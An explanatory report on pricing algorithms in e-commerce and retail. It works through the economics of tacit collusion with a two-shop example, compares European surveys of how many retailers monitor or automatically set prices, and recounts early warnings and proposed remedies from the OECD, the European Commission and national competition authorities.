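# Pricing algorithms in e-commerce and retail: how widely they are used and why regulators fear tacit collusion

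## Pricing algorithms and tacit collusion: the basic ideas

A pricing algorithm is software that uses data, such as rivals' prices, stock levels or past sales, to recommend or set the price of a product. Petrol stations, online sellers and other retailers use such software. Since about 2016 competition authorities have warned that it might keep prices high even where sellers have no agreement, an outcome economists call tacit collusion. The theory of tacit collusion is decades older than the software. It holds that whether prices stay high depends largely on how quickly a seller can respond when a rival cuts its price.

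### What the software does

Pricing software can monitor rivals' prices and leave the decision to a manager, recommend a price for a person to approve, or set the price itself without anyone approving each change. Online sellers usually call software that sets prices itself a repricer.

Authorities disagree about whether software that only monitors prices counts as a pricing algorithm. *Pricing algorithms* (2018), a working paper from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), includes software that monitors, recommends or sets prices. *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), from Canada's Competition Bureau, limits the term to software that sets or recommends prices and treats market monitoring as a separate use. The choice of definition affects any count of users, since a shop that only monitors its rivals is a user under the British definition but not the Canadian one.

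A rule-based algorithm follows instructions that a person set in advance. Amazon's "Match Low Price" feature, which the CMA gives as an example, lets independent sellers automatically match the lowest competing offer. The seller chooses which competitors to include based on item condition, delivery method, customer ratings and handling time. The software does not learn from the results, so the rule stays the same until somebody rewrites it.

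A learning algorithm works out its own pricing policy from data or by trial and error. A very simple one changes the price slightly, then keeps moving it in the same direction if revenue rises and reverses if revenue falls. Commercial products are more elaborate. One supplier of repricers to Amazon sellers told the CMA that its software uses a client's past prices and profits, as well as rivals' prices, stock levels and customer feedback, and weighs the gain from a higher price against the sales it would lose. A client can also give it a target, such as a certain share of the Buy Box, the default offer on a product page. With such complex software, the seller may not know why a price went up. Profit might have risen because the software found new customers, because it charged loyal ones more, or because rivals had stopped competing hard.

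Personalised pricing means charging different customers different prices for the same product based on data about them. The Competition Bureau gives the example of a hotel that offers a business traveller and a bargain hunter different deals for the same dates. Dynamic pricing, by contrast, varies the price with market conditions such as demand, stock and the time of day. In practice, a firm may feed both sorts of data into one program, which makes the two harder to separate. The distinction still matters for collusion because a price shown to only one customer is hard for rivals to observe, and they cannot respond to a price cut they do not observe. The CMA concluded for this reason that extensive personalised pricing would make tacit collusion significantly less likely.

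### Explicit and tacit collusion

Collusion means that competing firms hold prices above the competitive price, the one that would result if each firm chose its best price without any threat of later punishment. In explicit collusion, the firms agree to do this through some form of communication, and the arrangement is called a cartel. In tacit collusion, there is no agreement, but each firm keeps its price up because it expects that undercutting the others would provoke them to cut their prices too. Some authorities prefer the term "tacit coordination" because "collusion" suggests a conspiracy.

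Customers pay the same inflated price in both cases, but the law treats the two very differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its members on competition policy, explains in *Algorithms and Collusion* (2017) that economists regard collusion as a market outcome, while competition law is concerned with how firms reach it. Statutes generally prohibit anti-competitive agreements, not high prices as such. A cartel that uses software to carry out its agreement is still a cartel, and the CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes that conduct as "unambiguously illegal".

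Tacit collusion leaves no agreement to prosecute. Each seller looks at its rivals' prices, which are often public, and chooses the price that suits it best. A court can order firms to stop making agreements, but ordering them to ignore rivals' prices would be much harder and would also forbid much ordinary competition. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) notes that firms in the EU may adapt to the existing or expected conduct of their competitors as long as they decide their own policies independently. EU law partly covers the grey area between a cartel and independent conduct with the concept of a concerted practice.

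Learning algorithms challenge this division. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) recounts that US law has relied for more than a century on banning backroom deals to keep prices fair, an approach that depends on finding explicit collusion. Two programs that each adjust prices in response to new data could keep prices high without any explicit agreement.

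A high price alone does not prove collusion of either kind. In 2011, two Amazon sellers offered *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on developmental biology. One seller's software set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, while the other's set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each full round of repricing raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached $23 million before one of the sellers noticed. The CMA attributed this to missing sanity checks. Neither pricing rule included any threat of punishment, and no customer was going to pay that price.

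### When undercutting pays

Economists have a standard condition for whether tacit collusion can last. Suppose that firms set prices once per period, and that if one of them undercuts, all of them charge the competitive price from the next period onwards. Three levels of profit matter to each firm:

- K, the collusive profit, is what it earns per period while everyone keeps the price up.
- D, the deviation profit, is what it earns in the one period when it undercuts and its rivals have not yet reacted.
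- N, the competitive profit, is what it earns per period once collusion has broken down.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight the firm puts on profit one period later. If the interest rate per period is R, then δ = 1/(1 + R), so a patient firm has a δ close to 1. Keeping the price up for ever is worth K + δK + δ²K and so on, which adds up to K/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth D now and N in every later period, or D + δN/(1 − δ). The firm keeps its price up if the first sum is at least as large as the second, and rearranging gives:

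δ ≥ (D − K) / (D − N)

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating. The bottom is the difference between a firm's profit in the period when it cheats and its profit in each competitive period that follows. Collusion is easier to sustain when the fraction is small, because then even fairly impatient firms will choose not to cheat.

For example, two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them 8 per unit. Both charge 12 and they split 100 customers a day evenly, so each earns 50 × 4 = 200 a day. If one shop cuts its price to just under 12, it gets all 100 customers and earns about 400. If both charge the competitive price of 8, neither earns anything. The threshold is then (400 − 200) / (400 − 0), or one half. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derived the same figure for any two firms with identical goods and equal costs in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a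 report for the European Commission.

At an interest rate of 5% a year, profit a week from now is worth about 99.9% as much as profit today, so even shops that repriced weekly would easily meet the threshold of one half if the threatened price war lasted for ever. But price wars do end, and Ivaldi and colleagues give a reason why firms would want them to. A firm that cannot see its rival's price has to guess from its own sales whether the rival has cheated or demand has merely dipped. Some wars will therefore start by mistake, so the firms do best to make them just long enough to deter cheating.

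Suppose, then, that the two shops go back to 12 after a price war of five days. The war costs the shop that started it 5 × 200 = 1,000 in lost profit. Undercutting brings in an extra 200 for each day that the rival fails to react, so the rival's reaction time decides the matter. (Interest over a few days is too small to count, and the one-hour figure spreads customers evenly over the day.)

| Rival's reaction time | Extra profit from undercutting | Profit lost in the price war | Does undercutting pay? |
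|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,400 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 5 days | 1,000 | 1,000 | Breaks even |
| 1 day | 200 | 1,000 | No |
| 1 hour | about 8 | 1,000 | No |

The CMA noted in 2018 that automated data collection and pricing could let a shop respond to a rival's price change within minutes, where a shop without an algorithm might have taken a few days. Faster reactions also mean that a shorter price war is enough to deter a price cut. If rivals take an hour to react, any price war longer than an hour would wipe out the gain from the cut.

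In a mathematical annex to its 2017 paper, the OECD worked out the limiting case of this argument. The discount factor in its model covers the total time rivals need to detect a price cut and respond to it. As that time shrinks to zero, the discount factor rises to 1, and collusion becomes sustainable whenever it is more profitable for every firm than competition.

This result shows that firms could sustain tacit collusion once it had begun. Theory explains little about how they would begin, as Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge. The two shops could sustain a price of 12, but they could equally sustain 10 or 9, and they need some way to settle on the same price without talking to each other.

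A second difficulty is that the punishment has to be believable. In the example the rival also forgoes 1,000 during the price war, so it needs a long-term reason to fight. Software that maximizes profit on each separate sale doesn't take long-term gains into account, and the CMA judged it less likely to lead to coordination than software that puts weight on future profits. The CMA also doubted that letting an algorithm set prices removes the temptation to cheat, since a firm may be able to rewrite the algorithm as easily as it changes a price. This objection is weaker once both shops have fast software that punishes price cuts, because a cut made by a rewritten algorithm is still punished within the hour, but it is a stronger reason to doubt that both shops would choose such software in the first place.

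### Markets where collusion comes more easily

Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers, because each firm has a smaller share of the collusive profit to protect and more customers to steal. The threshold for the discount factor rises from one half with two firms to 1 − 1/n with n identical firms, which is two thirds for three firms and nine tenths for ten. If five shops split the 100 customers, each earns 80 a day. A shop that undercuts gains an extra 320 a day until its rivals react, then loses 400 over a five-day price war. Undercutting is therefore profitable if the rivals take longer than a day and a quarter to react. If they react within an hour, the gain is only about 13, far less than the loss from the price war. In theory, faster reactions can thus offset a larger number of sellers, and the OECD has argued that algorithms make the number of competitors less relevant.

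Identical goods help too, because the sellers have only one price to settle on and any cut is obvious. When products differ, a seller may not know what its rivals would count as an attack. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of a Christmas promotion, which might or might not fall within the spirit of tacit collusion. Visible prices also help, because sellers don't have to guess what their rivals are charging, and wrong guesses can start price wars. Barriers to entry matter because if newcomers can easily open a shop and charge 9, the incumbents have little future profit to lose by cheating today.

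Pricing software changes only some of these conditions. According to the OECD, it makes prices more visible to rivals and lets firms react faster, both of which favour collusion. Its effect on entry is unclear. It may also give some firms better technology or lower costs than others, which makes a common price harder to maintain, and it does not make different products more alike.

### How the same software can lower prices

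Automatic pricing saves labour and reduces mistakes. In 2026 the CMA listed lower costs and lower barriers to entry among the benefits. Where shops compete, some of the saving reaches customers. If software cut the cost in the example from 8 to 7, the competitive price would also fall to 7.

Pricing algorithms also help shops sell goods that spoil. A sandwich left over at closing time is worth nothing to the shop, though a late customer would have paid something for it. If software lowers the price during the day, the shop can sell the sandwich instead of throwing it away. More generally, shops have fewer empty shelves and fewer unsold goods when prices closely follow supply and demand. However, the OECD reports a complaint that constant price changes make it hard for customers to decide when to buy and for sellers without algorithms to keep up.

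Software can also undercut faster. A shop whose wholesale cost drops overnight can pass the saving on before it opens, and if its rival is slow to respond, it can take that rival's customers for days. How long a price cut goes unmatched depends on how quickly the rival reacts, so repricing software can make a market more competitive when the rival still changes prices by hand once a week. Once both sellers use such software, a rule such as "match the lowest price" passes every cut on to customers at once but leaves each seller with very little to gain from making one.

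## How many retailers use pricing algorithms: the official surveys

Several European competition authorities have asked retailers whether they use pricing software. The European Commission ran the largest survey in 2015 and 2016 and received answers from 1,051 online retailers. About a third used software to track rivals' prices, but only about 11% let software change any of their own prices. Smaller surveys in Denmark, Norway and Portugal between 2016 and 2021 found that 6% to 20% of sellers used software to set prices.

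### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened an inquiry into e-commerce in May 2015. It mainly wanted to know whether manufacturers were using contracts to restrict what online shops could do, and pricing software was a side issue. The results are in its *Final report on the E-commerce Sector Inquiry* (2017), a staff document.

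Nobody had a complete list of online retailers in the EU, so the Commission built one from commercial databases and information from trade associations. It selected every relevant large company it could find contact details for, then added smaller companies at random in each member state. The questionnaires went mainly to businesses in the nine product groups that sell most online, which did not include groceries or petrol: clothing and shoes; consumer electronics; household appliances; computer games and software; toys and childcare articles; books, music and films; cosmetics and healthcare; sports equipment; and house and garden.

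Companies filled in one questionnaire per website, so a company with a German site and a French site counts as two retailers. Nearly a third of the answers (338) came from Germany, six from Croatia and five from Luxembourg. The Commission warned readers not to treat the results as statistics in the strict sense.

According to the Commission, 53% of the retailers tracked competitors' online prices, and 67% of those used software to do so. These programs, often called spiders, collect prices from rival websites. Some can cover several hundred sites almost in real time and alert the user when a price departs from a preset level. Larger companies tracked prices more often than smaller ones.

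The Commission then asked the 343 retailers with tracking software whether they changed their own prices in response. Of these, 78% did: 43% by hand, 8% automatically and 27% both ways. The Commission gave the example of a rule that automatically sets the price 1% below the lowest price among a chosen group of competitors.

These percentages apply only to the 343 retailers that used the software. Eight per cent of them is about 27 retailers and 27% is about 93, so about 120 retailers, or 11% of all 1,051, automated at least some of their price changes. The Norwegian Competition Authority's *What effect can algorithms have on competition?* (2021) contains the same calculation. Only about 27 retailers, fewer than 3% of respondents, relied on automatic changes alone. Another 147 or so, 14% of respondents, used software to watch their rivals but changed prices by hand.

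The Commission reported that 53% of retailers tracked rivals' prices, but its count of 515 is only 49% of the 1,051 retailers in the survey. The 53% would be correct if only about 970 retailers answered that question. In that case, the share that changed prices automatically would be about 12%, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

Personalised pricing was even rarer. About 87% of the retailers told the Commission that they did not set prices by tracking individual customers' online behaviour, and only 2% said that they did or had done so.

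### How the 67% came to be misread

Of the 515 retailers that tracked rivals' prices, two thirds used software to do so. About a third of those software users, or 23% of all the retailers that tracked rivals, let the software change any of their own prices. The European Commission misstated this in the short report it sent to the Council and the European Parliament alongside the long staff document. It wrote that two thirds of the retailers that track rivals' prices use "automatic software programmes that adjust their own prices".

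One of the long document's summaries also contains an error. It says that 67% of retailers use software to monitor competitors, but omits that the figure covers only retailers that monitor competitors at all. A reader who combines the two passages will conclude that 67% of online retailers reprice automatically, about six times the share that the detailed answers support.

The error also affects how readers understand the Commission's concern. In the same paragraph of the short report, the Commission warned that "wide-scale use" of such software might harm competition in some market conditions. Its survey had found wide use of tracking software but much less use of automatic repricing.

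### The Commission's warning about monitoring

In the staff document, the Commission gave a fuller warning that applied even without automatic repricing. It wrote that price-monitoring software could help retailers sustain both tacit and explicit collusion, because it lets them notice sooner when one of them departs from the collusive price. The software also helps manufacturers find shops that sell below the recommended price and put pressure on them. The Commission pursued this practice in cases against electronics manufacturers in 2018.

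In the earlier example of two shops, a reaction within a day was enough to make undercutting unprofitable. A manager who checks competitors' prices every morning and changes prices by hand can react that quickly. The Commission's warning therefore applies to the one-third of retailers that used tracking software, including those that never let it change prices.

The Commission offered no evidence that any of these retailers had colluded. It reported that easy price comparison had strengthened price competition, both online and in shops. Most retailers that explained why they charged different prices online and in shops said their online prices were lower because online competition was more intense. Easy price comparison helps customers find cheaper shops, but it also helps rivals notice price cuts, and the survey could not show which effect was larger.

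### Norway

The Norwegian Competition Authority selected 54 companies that sold to Norwegian consumers, three to five from each category. The companies ranged from sports shops and furniture sellers to grocers, pharmacies, airlines and car hire firms. The authority picked the largest companies where it had market shares or turnover figures. It found that 55% of respondents monitored competitors automatically. Only ten companies, reported as 20%, used algorithms that set prices.

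The most common kind of rule set a product's price above, below or equal to a competitor's, often within a minimum and a maximum. One company said it sorted its products into groups and gave each group a list of competitors, a rule such as following the market price, and a limit such as a minimum profit of 20%. Several companies used automatic pricing for only part of their range. The very few that used artificial intelligence did so to find profitable prices or to estimate how many units they would sell at each price.

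Some respondents owned software that could set prices but kept that function switched off. Others let it propose prices and had staff approve each one. The main worry was an expensive mistake. Ten companies in the survey were already pricing automatically, although one retailer that planned to buy a recommendation system wrote that "no retailer would use such a system for fully automatic pricing".

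The Norwegian answers also show that a company with monitoring software can still react slowly. Most monitoring companies collected data daily, and some several times a day, but one collected prices every day and reviewed them only once a week. A rival that undercuts this company might keep the extra customers for up to seven days, long enough for undercutting to be profitable in the example of the two shops. Of the companies that used monitoring algorithms, 86% considered competitors' prices when deciding whether to change their own, but that figure does not measure how quickly they acted.

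### Portugal

Portugal's competition authority described two surveys in its contribution to the OECD's *Algorithmic competition* (2023), a collection of notes by national authorities. In April 2019 it questioned 38 companies with a prominent online presence, including general retailers, specialist shops and transport services. It found that 37% used software to track competitors' prices and 8% used software to set their own prices automatically.

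In a sample this small, each percentage represents only a few firms. Rodrigues (2021), who was chief economist at the authority, gives a fuller breakdown of its data in *An enforcer's view on competition and algorithms in the digital economy*. Her percentages correspond to 14 companies with tracking software, of which ten adjusted their prices by hand, one did so automatically and three did not adjust them. In the full sample of 38, three companies set prices automatically, so at least two of them were apparently not responding to prices collected by tracking software.

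In its second survey, in November 2021, the authority questioned 86 online retailers of electronics and household appliances, from major chains to single-shop firms. Of these, 17 (20%) used software to set prices automatically, 8% for all their products and 12% for some. Only three of the 17 had software that took competitors' prices into account.

Large retailers were much more likely than smaller ones to monitor competitors' prices systematically (73% versus 29%). Of those that did, all the large retailers used software or bought the data, while more than half of the smaller ones checked prices by hand. The authority found no such link between a firm's size and its use of automatic pricing.

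### Denmark

*Prisalgoritmer* (2021), an article from the Danish competition authority, the Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen, reports that 17% of 106 e-commerce firms used pricing algorithms. But consultants carried out the survey in 2016, around the time of the Commission's inquiry. The Danish authority gave that date in its note for the OECD's *Algorithmic competition*, where it added that another 10% of the firms planned to start using such software.

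The Danish definition was also broad, covering programs that only supply information for a pricing decision, programs that recommend a price and programs that set one. Some firms used more than one type. Of the 17 firms that used any algorithm, nearly 60% received recommendations and about 35%, or six firms, let the software set prices directly. Those six firms were about 6% of the whole sample.

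The Danish electronics retailer Power had gone much further. It advertised that its algorithms scanned competitors' prices and updated its own up to 12 times a day, online and in its shops. Most firms in the survey had no such plans. Among those without pricing algorithms, 65% thought people were better suited to setting prices, and 14% said they knew too little about the software.

### Why the percentages are hard to compare

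The table shows results as shares of each survey's full sample. Some figures are calculated from the published counts and percentages: the Danish figures for rivals' prices and direct price-setting, the EU figures, and the last Portuguese figure.

| Survey and date | Sample | Question about rivals' prices, and answer | Question about automatic pricing, and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2015–16 | 1,051 retailer websites, mainly in nine product groups | Uses software to track them: 33% | Changes at least some prices automatically in response to them: 11% |
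| Denmark, 2016 | 106 e-commerce firms | Uses them in a pricing algorithm: 8% | Uses any pricing algorithm, including for information or advice: 17%. Lets it set prices directly: 6% |
| Portugal, 2019 | 38 prominent companies, mostly large | Uses software to track them: 37% | Uses software to set prices automatically: 8% |
| Norway, published 2021 | 54 companies, chosen mainly for size or prominence | Monitors them automatically, including through outside data sources: 55% | Uses an algorithm that sets prices automatically: 20% |
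| Portugal, 2021 | 86 online retailers of electronics and appliances | Uses software or bought data to monitor them: 21% | Sets prices automatically for some or all products: 20%. Takes rivals' prices into account: 3% |

Whether a shop is counted depends on what each survey asks and how it groups the answers. A shop that buys a daily file of competitors' prices, runs it through a program that recommends new prices and has a manager approve them would count as a user of pricing algorithms in Denmark, but only as a user of automatic monitoring in Norway. The Portuguese authority would have left it out of the 37% in 2019, because bought data and tracking software were separate answers, but included it in the 21% in 2021, when the published figure combined the two.

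The other shop has a program that marks down slow-selling stock regardless of competitors' prices. It would count as an automatic pricer in Denmark, Norway and Portugal. The Commission would have missed it, because it asked about automatic price changes only if a retailer already used tracking software. In Portugal in 2021, 14 of the 17 automatic pricers had software that did not use rivals' prices. If the Commission had asked the same 86 retailers its own questions, it would have found at most three automatic repricers.

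The Commission's narrower question is more useful for studying tacit collusion, because a program that ignores competitors' prices cannot match a price cut. A survey of automation in general would need the broader question. The Portuguese figure of 20% and the Commission's 11% come from different questions, so the gap between them is not evidence that automatic responses to rivals became more common.

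The results depend just as much on which companies are surveyed. In Portugal in 2021, 73% of the large retailers surveyed monitored their competitors, against 35% of the full sample. The Norwegian sample and the first Portuguese one consisted mostly of big or prominent companies, whereas the Commission deliberately included small ones. Portugal's results for automatic pricing rose from 8% in 2019 to 20% in 2021, but the authority pointed out that the two samples differed markedly in industry and company size, which makes any trend hard to assess.

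Chance alone could also produce large differences. Even if the 38 Portuguese companies had been a random sample, finding three users among them would be consistent with a true share between roughly 3% and 21%. That range includes every figure for automatic pricing in the table.

The share of companies using pricing software is also a poor measure of how many purchases it affects. The Danish authority noted that its 17% probably covered a larger share of sales if bigger firms were more likely to use the software. But a count of companies could also overstate the software's reach, because a retailer that automates the prices of a few products counts as much as one that automates its whole catalogue. A broad average could also be misleading for a single market. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, found that three of Sweden's four major petrol chains used rule-based algorithms from outside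 suppliers, while only a handful of stations used artificial intelligence.

Averages across industries are a poor guide to the risk of collusion, which depends on whether shops selling the *same* product both use the software. If 11% of retailers used automatic repricing and were scattered at random, the chance that two given competitors both used it would be about 1%, but the chance is higher in industries where adoption is concentrated. In Norway, all or most respondents in some industries used monitoring algorithms, while in others nobody did. The software seemed to be more common where products were easy to compare, for instance because they carried a manufacturer's serial number. Economists also expect tacit collusion to be easiest when products are identical.

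The surveys also provide little information about independent sellers on marketplaces such as Amazon. The Norwegian authority did not measure these sellers' use of algorithms, but thought it reasonable to assume that algorithms were widespread there because both Amazon and outside suppliers offered them. The best evidence on these sellers comes from their prices.

### Learning algorithms

None of these surveys found many retailers using learning algorithms, the type that has worried regulators most. In 2021 Rodrigues saw no evidence that they were widely used. She distinguished them from the simple rules that suppliers often bundle with monitoring software, which can update a price within one to 30 minutes of a competitor's change.

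The two types may be hard to separate with a questionnaire, because simple rules can produce complicated behaviour when a seller combines them. Rodrigues gives the example of software that switches rules when it detects a price war, based on how often or how sharply prices have changed. The software does not learn, but a competitor watching the prices might think it had learned that undercutting was unprofitable. A retailer that rents its software may not know which type it has, and its answer to a question about artificial intelligence would then depend on how the supplier describes the product.

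### Job advertisements and newer evidence

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking at whom companies try to hire. For the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, the consultancy Højbjerre Brauer Schultz searched Danish job advertisements from 2007 to 2018 for skills related to pricing algorithms. The share of advertisements mentioning such skills more than tripled over the period, and most of these advertisements came from companies in trade and transport.

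The increase was about four advertisements per 10,000, which implies a rise from fewer than two to fewer than six. The figures show growing interest among employers, but not the share of shops that used the software. A large retailer that builds its own system may advertise for several specialists, while a small seller that rents a repricer has no reason to hire anyone. Advertisements should track adoption better where companies write their own programs, and 80% of the firms with pricing algorithms in the Danish survey had developed them internally. However, that figure comes from only 17 firms and dates from 2016.

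The job data are easier to compare over time than the surveys because the consultants applied the same method every year. They support the view that use was increasing in Denmark before 2019. In the 2016 survey, more than a third of the firms that used pricing algorithms planned to apply them to more of their products. In its 2023 note for the OECD, the Danish authority wrote that it expected use to have grown significantly since it collected its data.

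More recent official descriptions are consistent with the surveys but less precise. In its 2025 paper for the G7, the OECD wrote that an increasing number of firms in travel, entertainment, retail and platform services had moved to algorithmic pricing over the past decade, but it gave no percentage. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Marty and Warin, 2025), a submission to Canada's consultation on the subject, also describes increasing use across online markets. The newest survey answers in the table date from November 2021, and AI models have improved rapidly since then, so the low figures for learning algorithms may no longer hold.

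Authorities can also question the leading companies in one market instead of surveying retailers in general. According to MLex's *Grocery chain pricing comes under scrutiny in Denmark* (2025), the Danish authority was collecting information in March 2025 on whether the country's largest grocery chains let algorithms control parts of their pricing and what information those prices were based on.

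## The first warnings from competition authorities, 2016 to 2019

Competition authorities began to warn about pricing algorithms before they knew how many retailers used them. Two law professors, Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, published the main collusion scenarios in 2015. French and German officials took up the subject in 2016, the OECD in 2017 and the CMA in 2018. By then American and British authorities had caught poster sellers who used software to carry out a price-fixing agreement. But no authority had proved that software had led to tacit collusion, so warnings about it relied on economic theory and computer simulations.

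### Ezrachi and Stucke's four scenarios

Ezrachi and Stucke described four ways in which pricing software might keep prices high, first in a working paper and then in their book *Virtual Competition* (2016):

- Messenger: people at rival firms agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement.
- Hub and spoke: rival firms set their prices with the same algorithm or the same pool of data, often from an outside supplier.
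- Predictable agent: each firm separately designs software that reacts to rivals in a predictable way, for instance by following a price leader and punishing price cuts.
- Autonomous machine: each firm tells its software to maximise profit, and the software discovers by experiment that it earns more by not competing.

In the messenger scenario, firms run an ordinary cartel using algorithms. The predictable agent scenario involves no agreement, although the algorithm's designer may well hope that rivals will respond. In the autonomous machine scenario, the owner may not know that competition has stopped.

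The idea reached official documents in May 2016, when the French and German competition authorities published *Competition Law and Data*. The paper mainly examined whether large collections of data give companies market power, but it also discussed collusion. In a passage that the OECD later quoted, the authorities wrote that sophisticated algorithms had made an old debate about market transparency newly relevant. Competitors that could process all the available information and anticipate one another's reactions might find it easier to settle on a high price and keep it. The authorities presented this as a possibility and named no market where it had happened.

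Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took a firmer line in a speech in Berlin in March 2017. As the OECD reported, she said that companies "can't escape responsibility for collusion by hiding behind a computer program". Businesses would have to answer for what their automated systems did, so they needed to know how those systems worked. She also called for "compliance by design", meaning that companies should build pricing software that cannot collude.

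A company can easily follow that instruction in the messenger scenario, where somebody has to program the agreement into the software. Making an autonomous machine comply is harder, because there is no offer to refuse and no command to collude that a programmer could leave out.

### The OECD's four roles for algorithms

The OECD held a roundtable on algorithms and collusion in June 2017. In a background note, its staff sorted pricing software into four types by how it might help firms keep prices high: monitoring, parallel, signalling and self-learning algorithms.

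Monitoring algorithms collect rivals' prices, look for cuts and can retaliate at once. The OECD thought collecting the data might be the hardest step, because even when prices are public, a firm has to gather them from every rival in a usable form and keep them up to date. Price comparison websites already did this online. For petrol stations, the OECD described a 2008 prototype that read prices from mobile phone pictures. In a test on 52 images, the prototype found the price board 92.3% of the time and read the prices correctly 87.7% of the time. The OECD concluded that ordinary cartel law could deal with monitoring algorithms, because firms would still have to talk to each other to set up a cartel.

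Parallel algorithms make rivals' prices move together when costs or demand change, so a cartel does not have to risk meeting again each time. Rivals might share a program, buy one from the same supplier or automatically follow the price of a market leader. The OECD cited a real case of sharing. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, with fixing prices. He and other sellers had agreed on prices and shared algorithms that set prices according to the agreement.

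The OECD relied on an analogy between automatic following and tit for tat, the program that won a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament in the early 1980s. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had invited game theorists to submit programs for the game, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. It did well although the entrants had not coordinated their programs. But Axelrod's players had only two possible moves, whereas sellers have a range of possible prices and must settle on one.

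Sellers can use signalling algorithms to propose a price rise to rivals without talking to them. A shop that raises its price as a signal normally loses sales until its rivals follow, so every shop would rather another went first. The OECD suggested that software could raise a price briefly in the middle of the night, when rivals' software would detect the change but hardly any customers would see it.

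Its real example of signalling dated from the early 1990s, when US airlines sent their fares to a shared clearing house, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company. According to the Department of Justice, the airlines announced increases weeks ahead by listing fares with a future first sale date, then waited to see whether rivals matched them. The Department said they also used fare codes and footnotes to negotiate across several markets. The airlines settled the case and agreed to stop announcing most increases in advance. The case is good evidence that rivals can negotiate through published prices, but the Department accused the airlines of devising those signals themselves.

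The OECD thought it likely that self-learning algorithms, which learn faster than people, could arrive at a high price through high-speed trial and error, without anyone programming them to do so. It also thought they would find the most profitable joint price more easily, but admitted that it was still unclear how this would happen. Its evidence was two simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, one of them a final project for a machine-learning course at Stanford University. It knew of no case or investigation involving this form of collusion, and wrote that nobody yet had empirical evidence of how algorithms affected actual prices.

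### The argument that collusion would spread

Economists generally expected tacit collusion only in markets with very few sellers, perhaps only two. But the OECD claimed that algorithms could make collusion stable in virtually any market if they made prices visible enough and reactions fast enough.

The OECD considered eight factors that affect collusion. It expected algorithms to strengthen two that favour it (visible prices and frequent interaction) and two that work against it (innovation and cost differences), and judged the effect on the other four ambiguous or neutral. Since equal numbers of factors point each way, the broader claim that algorithms make collusion easier depends on the OECD's mathematical model, in which fast reactions outweigh everything else.

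With K, D and N again standing for the collusive, deviation and competitive profit, the OECD's condition for collusion to last is:

K ≥ D − (D − N) × e^(−r(T + L))

Here r is the interest rate, T is the time rivals need to notice a price cut and L is the time they then need to respond. The term e^(−r(T + L)) is the discount factor over the whole delay. As the delay shrinks to zero, the right-hand side falls to N, the limiting case described earlier, and the number of firms no longer matters.

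The formula is a poor guide to how much speed matters. With two identical shops and an interest rate of 5% a year, the condition holds even if the rival takes about 14 years to react. With 100 identical shops, it holds if they react within about 75 days. Shops could react that quickly long before they had pricing software, yet economists did not expect tacit collusion among 100 sellers. The condition is so easy to meet because the formula assumes a price war that never ends, unlike the five-day war in the earlier example. Something outside the formula, such as the difficulty of settling on a common price, must have kept large groups of sellers from colluding, and quicker reactions do not obviously remove that obstacle.

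The OECD called the model's assumptions strong, because perfectly visible prices and instant retaliation are rare. It also cited the economist Reinhard Selten, who showed in 1973 that when there are many firms, each has a reason to stay out of a cartel and benefit from the high prices the others maintain.

### Remedies that the OECD considered

Competition authorities could respond with powers they already had. The OECD suggested market studies to find out whether algorithmic collusion was common and where, and stricter reviews of mergers. Authorities had worried about coordination mainly when a merger cut the number of competitors from three to two, and they might now need to examine mergers that left three or four. They could also treat some uses of algorithms as "facilitating practices", conduct that makes collusion easier, and have firms commit to stopping them.

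The OECD cited the European Commission's e-commerce inquiry as an example of a useful market study. But it quoted the mistaken sentence from the Commission's short report, which gave the OECD's readers an exaggerated picture of automatic repricing.

It also discussed more intrusive measures, along with objections to each.

| Measure | How it might work | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of algorithms | An auditor checks that a program raises no competition concerns | The code may only contain an instruction to maximise profit, and audits may not keep pace with software that keeps learning |
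| Maximum prices | The state caps the price | Firms have less reason to innovate, and the cap may become the price on which they all settle |
| Less visible or slower prices | Rules encourage secret discounts, limit what firms publish or force them to wait before changing a price | Customers get less information, and prices adjust more slowly to supply and demand |
| Rules on design | Software may not react to the latest price changes or to a single rival's price, but may use the industry average | Firms may innovate less, and an authority has to check compliance |

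In the example of the two shops, a forced delay could make price cuts profitable again. If a rival had to wait seven days before responding, a shop would gain 1,400 by undercutting and lose 1,000 in the price war. But the delay would also stop the rival from matching an ordinary price cut, so its customers would pay more for a week. A rule against reacting to individual rivals has the same drawback. The OECD thought design rules would probably restrict competition less than price caps or forced delays. It recommended none of these measures because nobody had yet observed the conduct they would prevent.

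### Disagreement at the roundtable

Seven countries and a business association sent papers to the OECD roundtable. The *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) records a dispute over whether competition law had a gap. Some participants wanted to reconsider basic concepts, such as what counts as an agreement and whether tacit collusion should remain legal. Others replied that nobody knew how large the problem was, so it was too early to conclude that the law was inadequate.

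According to the same summary, some delegations offered evidence that automated pricing tools could facilitate tacit collusion. The evidence was weaker than that description suggests:

- The European Commission reported that about half of the retailers in its inquiry tracked competitors' prices, which is a measure of monitoring and not of collusion.
- Ukraine's authority described a case in which firms exchanged information online to help them fix prices.
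- Russia's authority reported that resellers used price-setting algorithms and considered this a threat to competition. A study by Singapore's authority came to similar conclusions.
- One of the experts explained how the publication of live petrol prices had enabled stations in Australia, Chile and Germany to raise their prices.

The petrol example comes closest to tacit collusion because it concerns actual price rises. However, it is evidence about publicly visible prices, which stations can read without a pricing algorithm.

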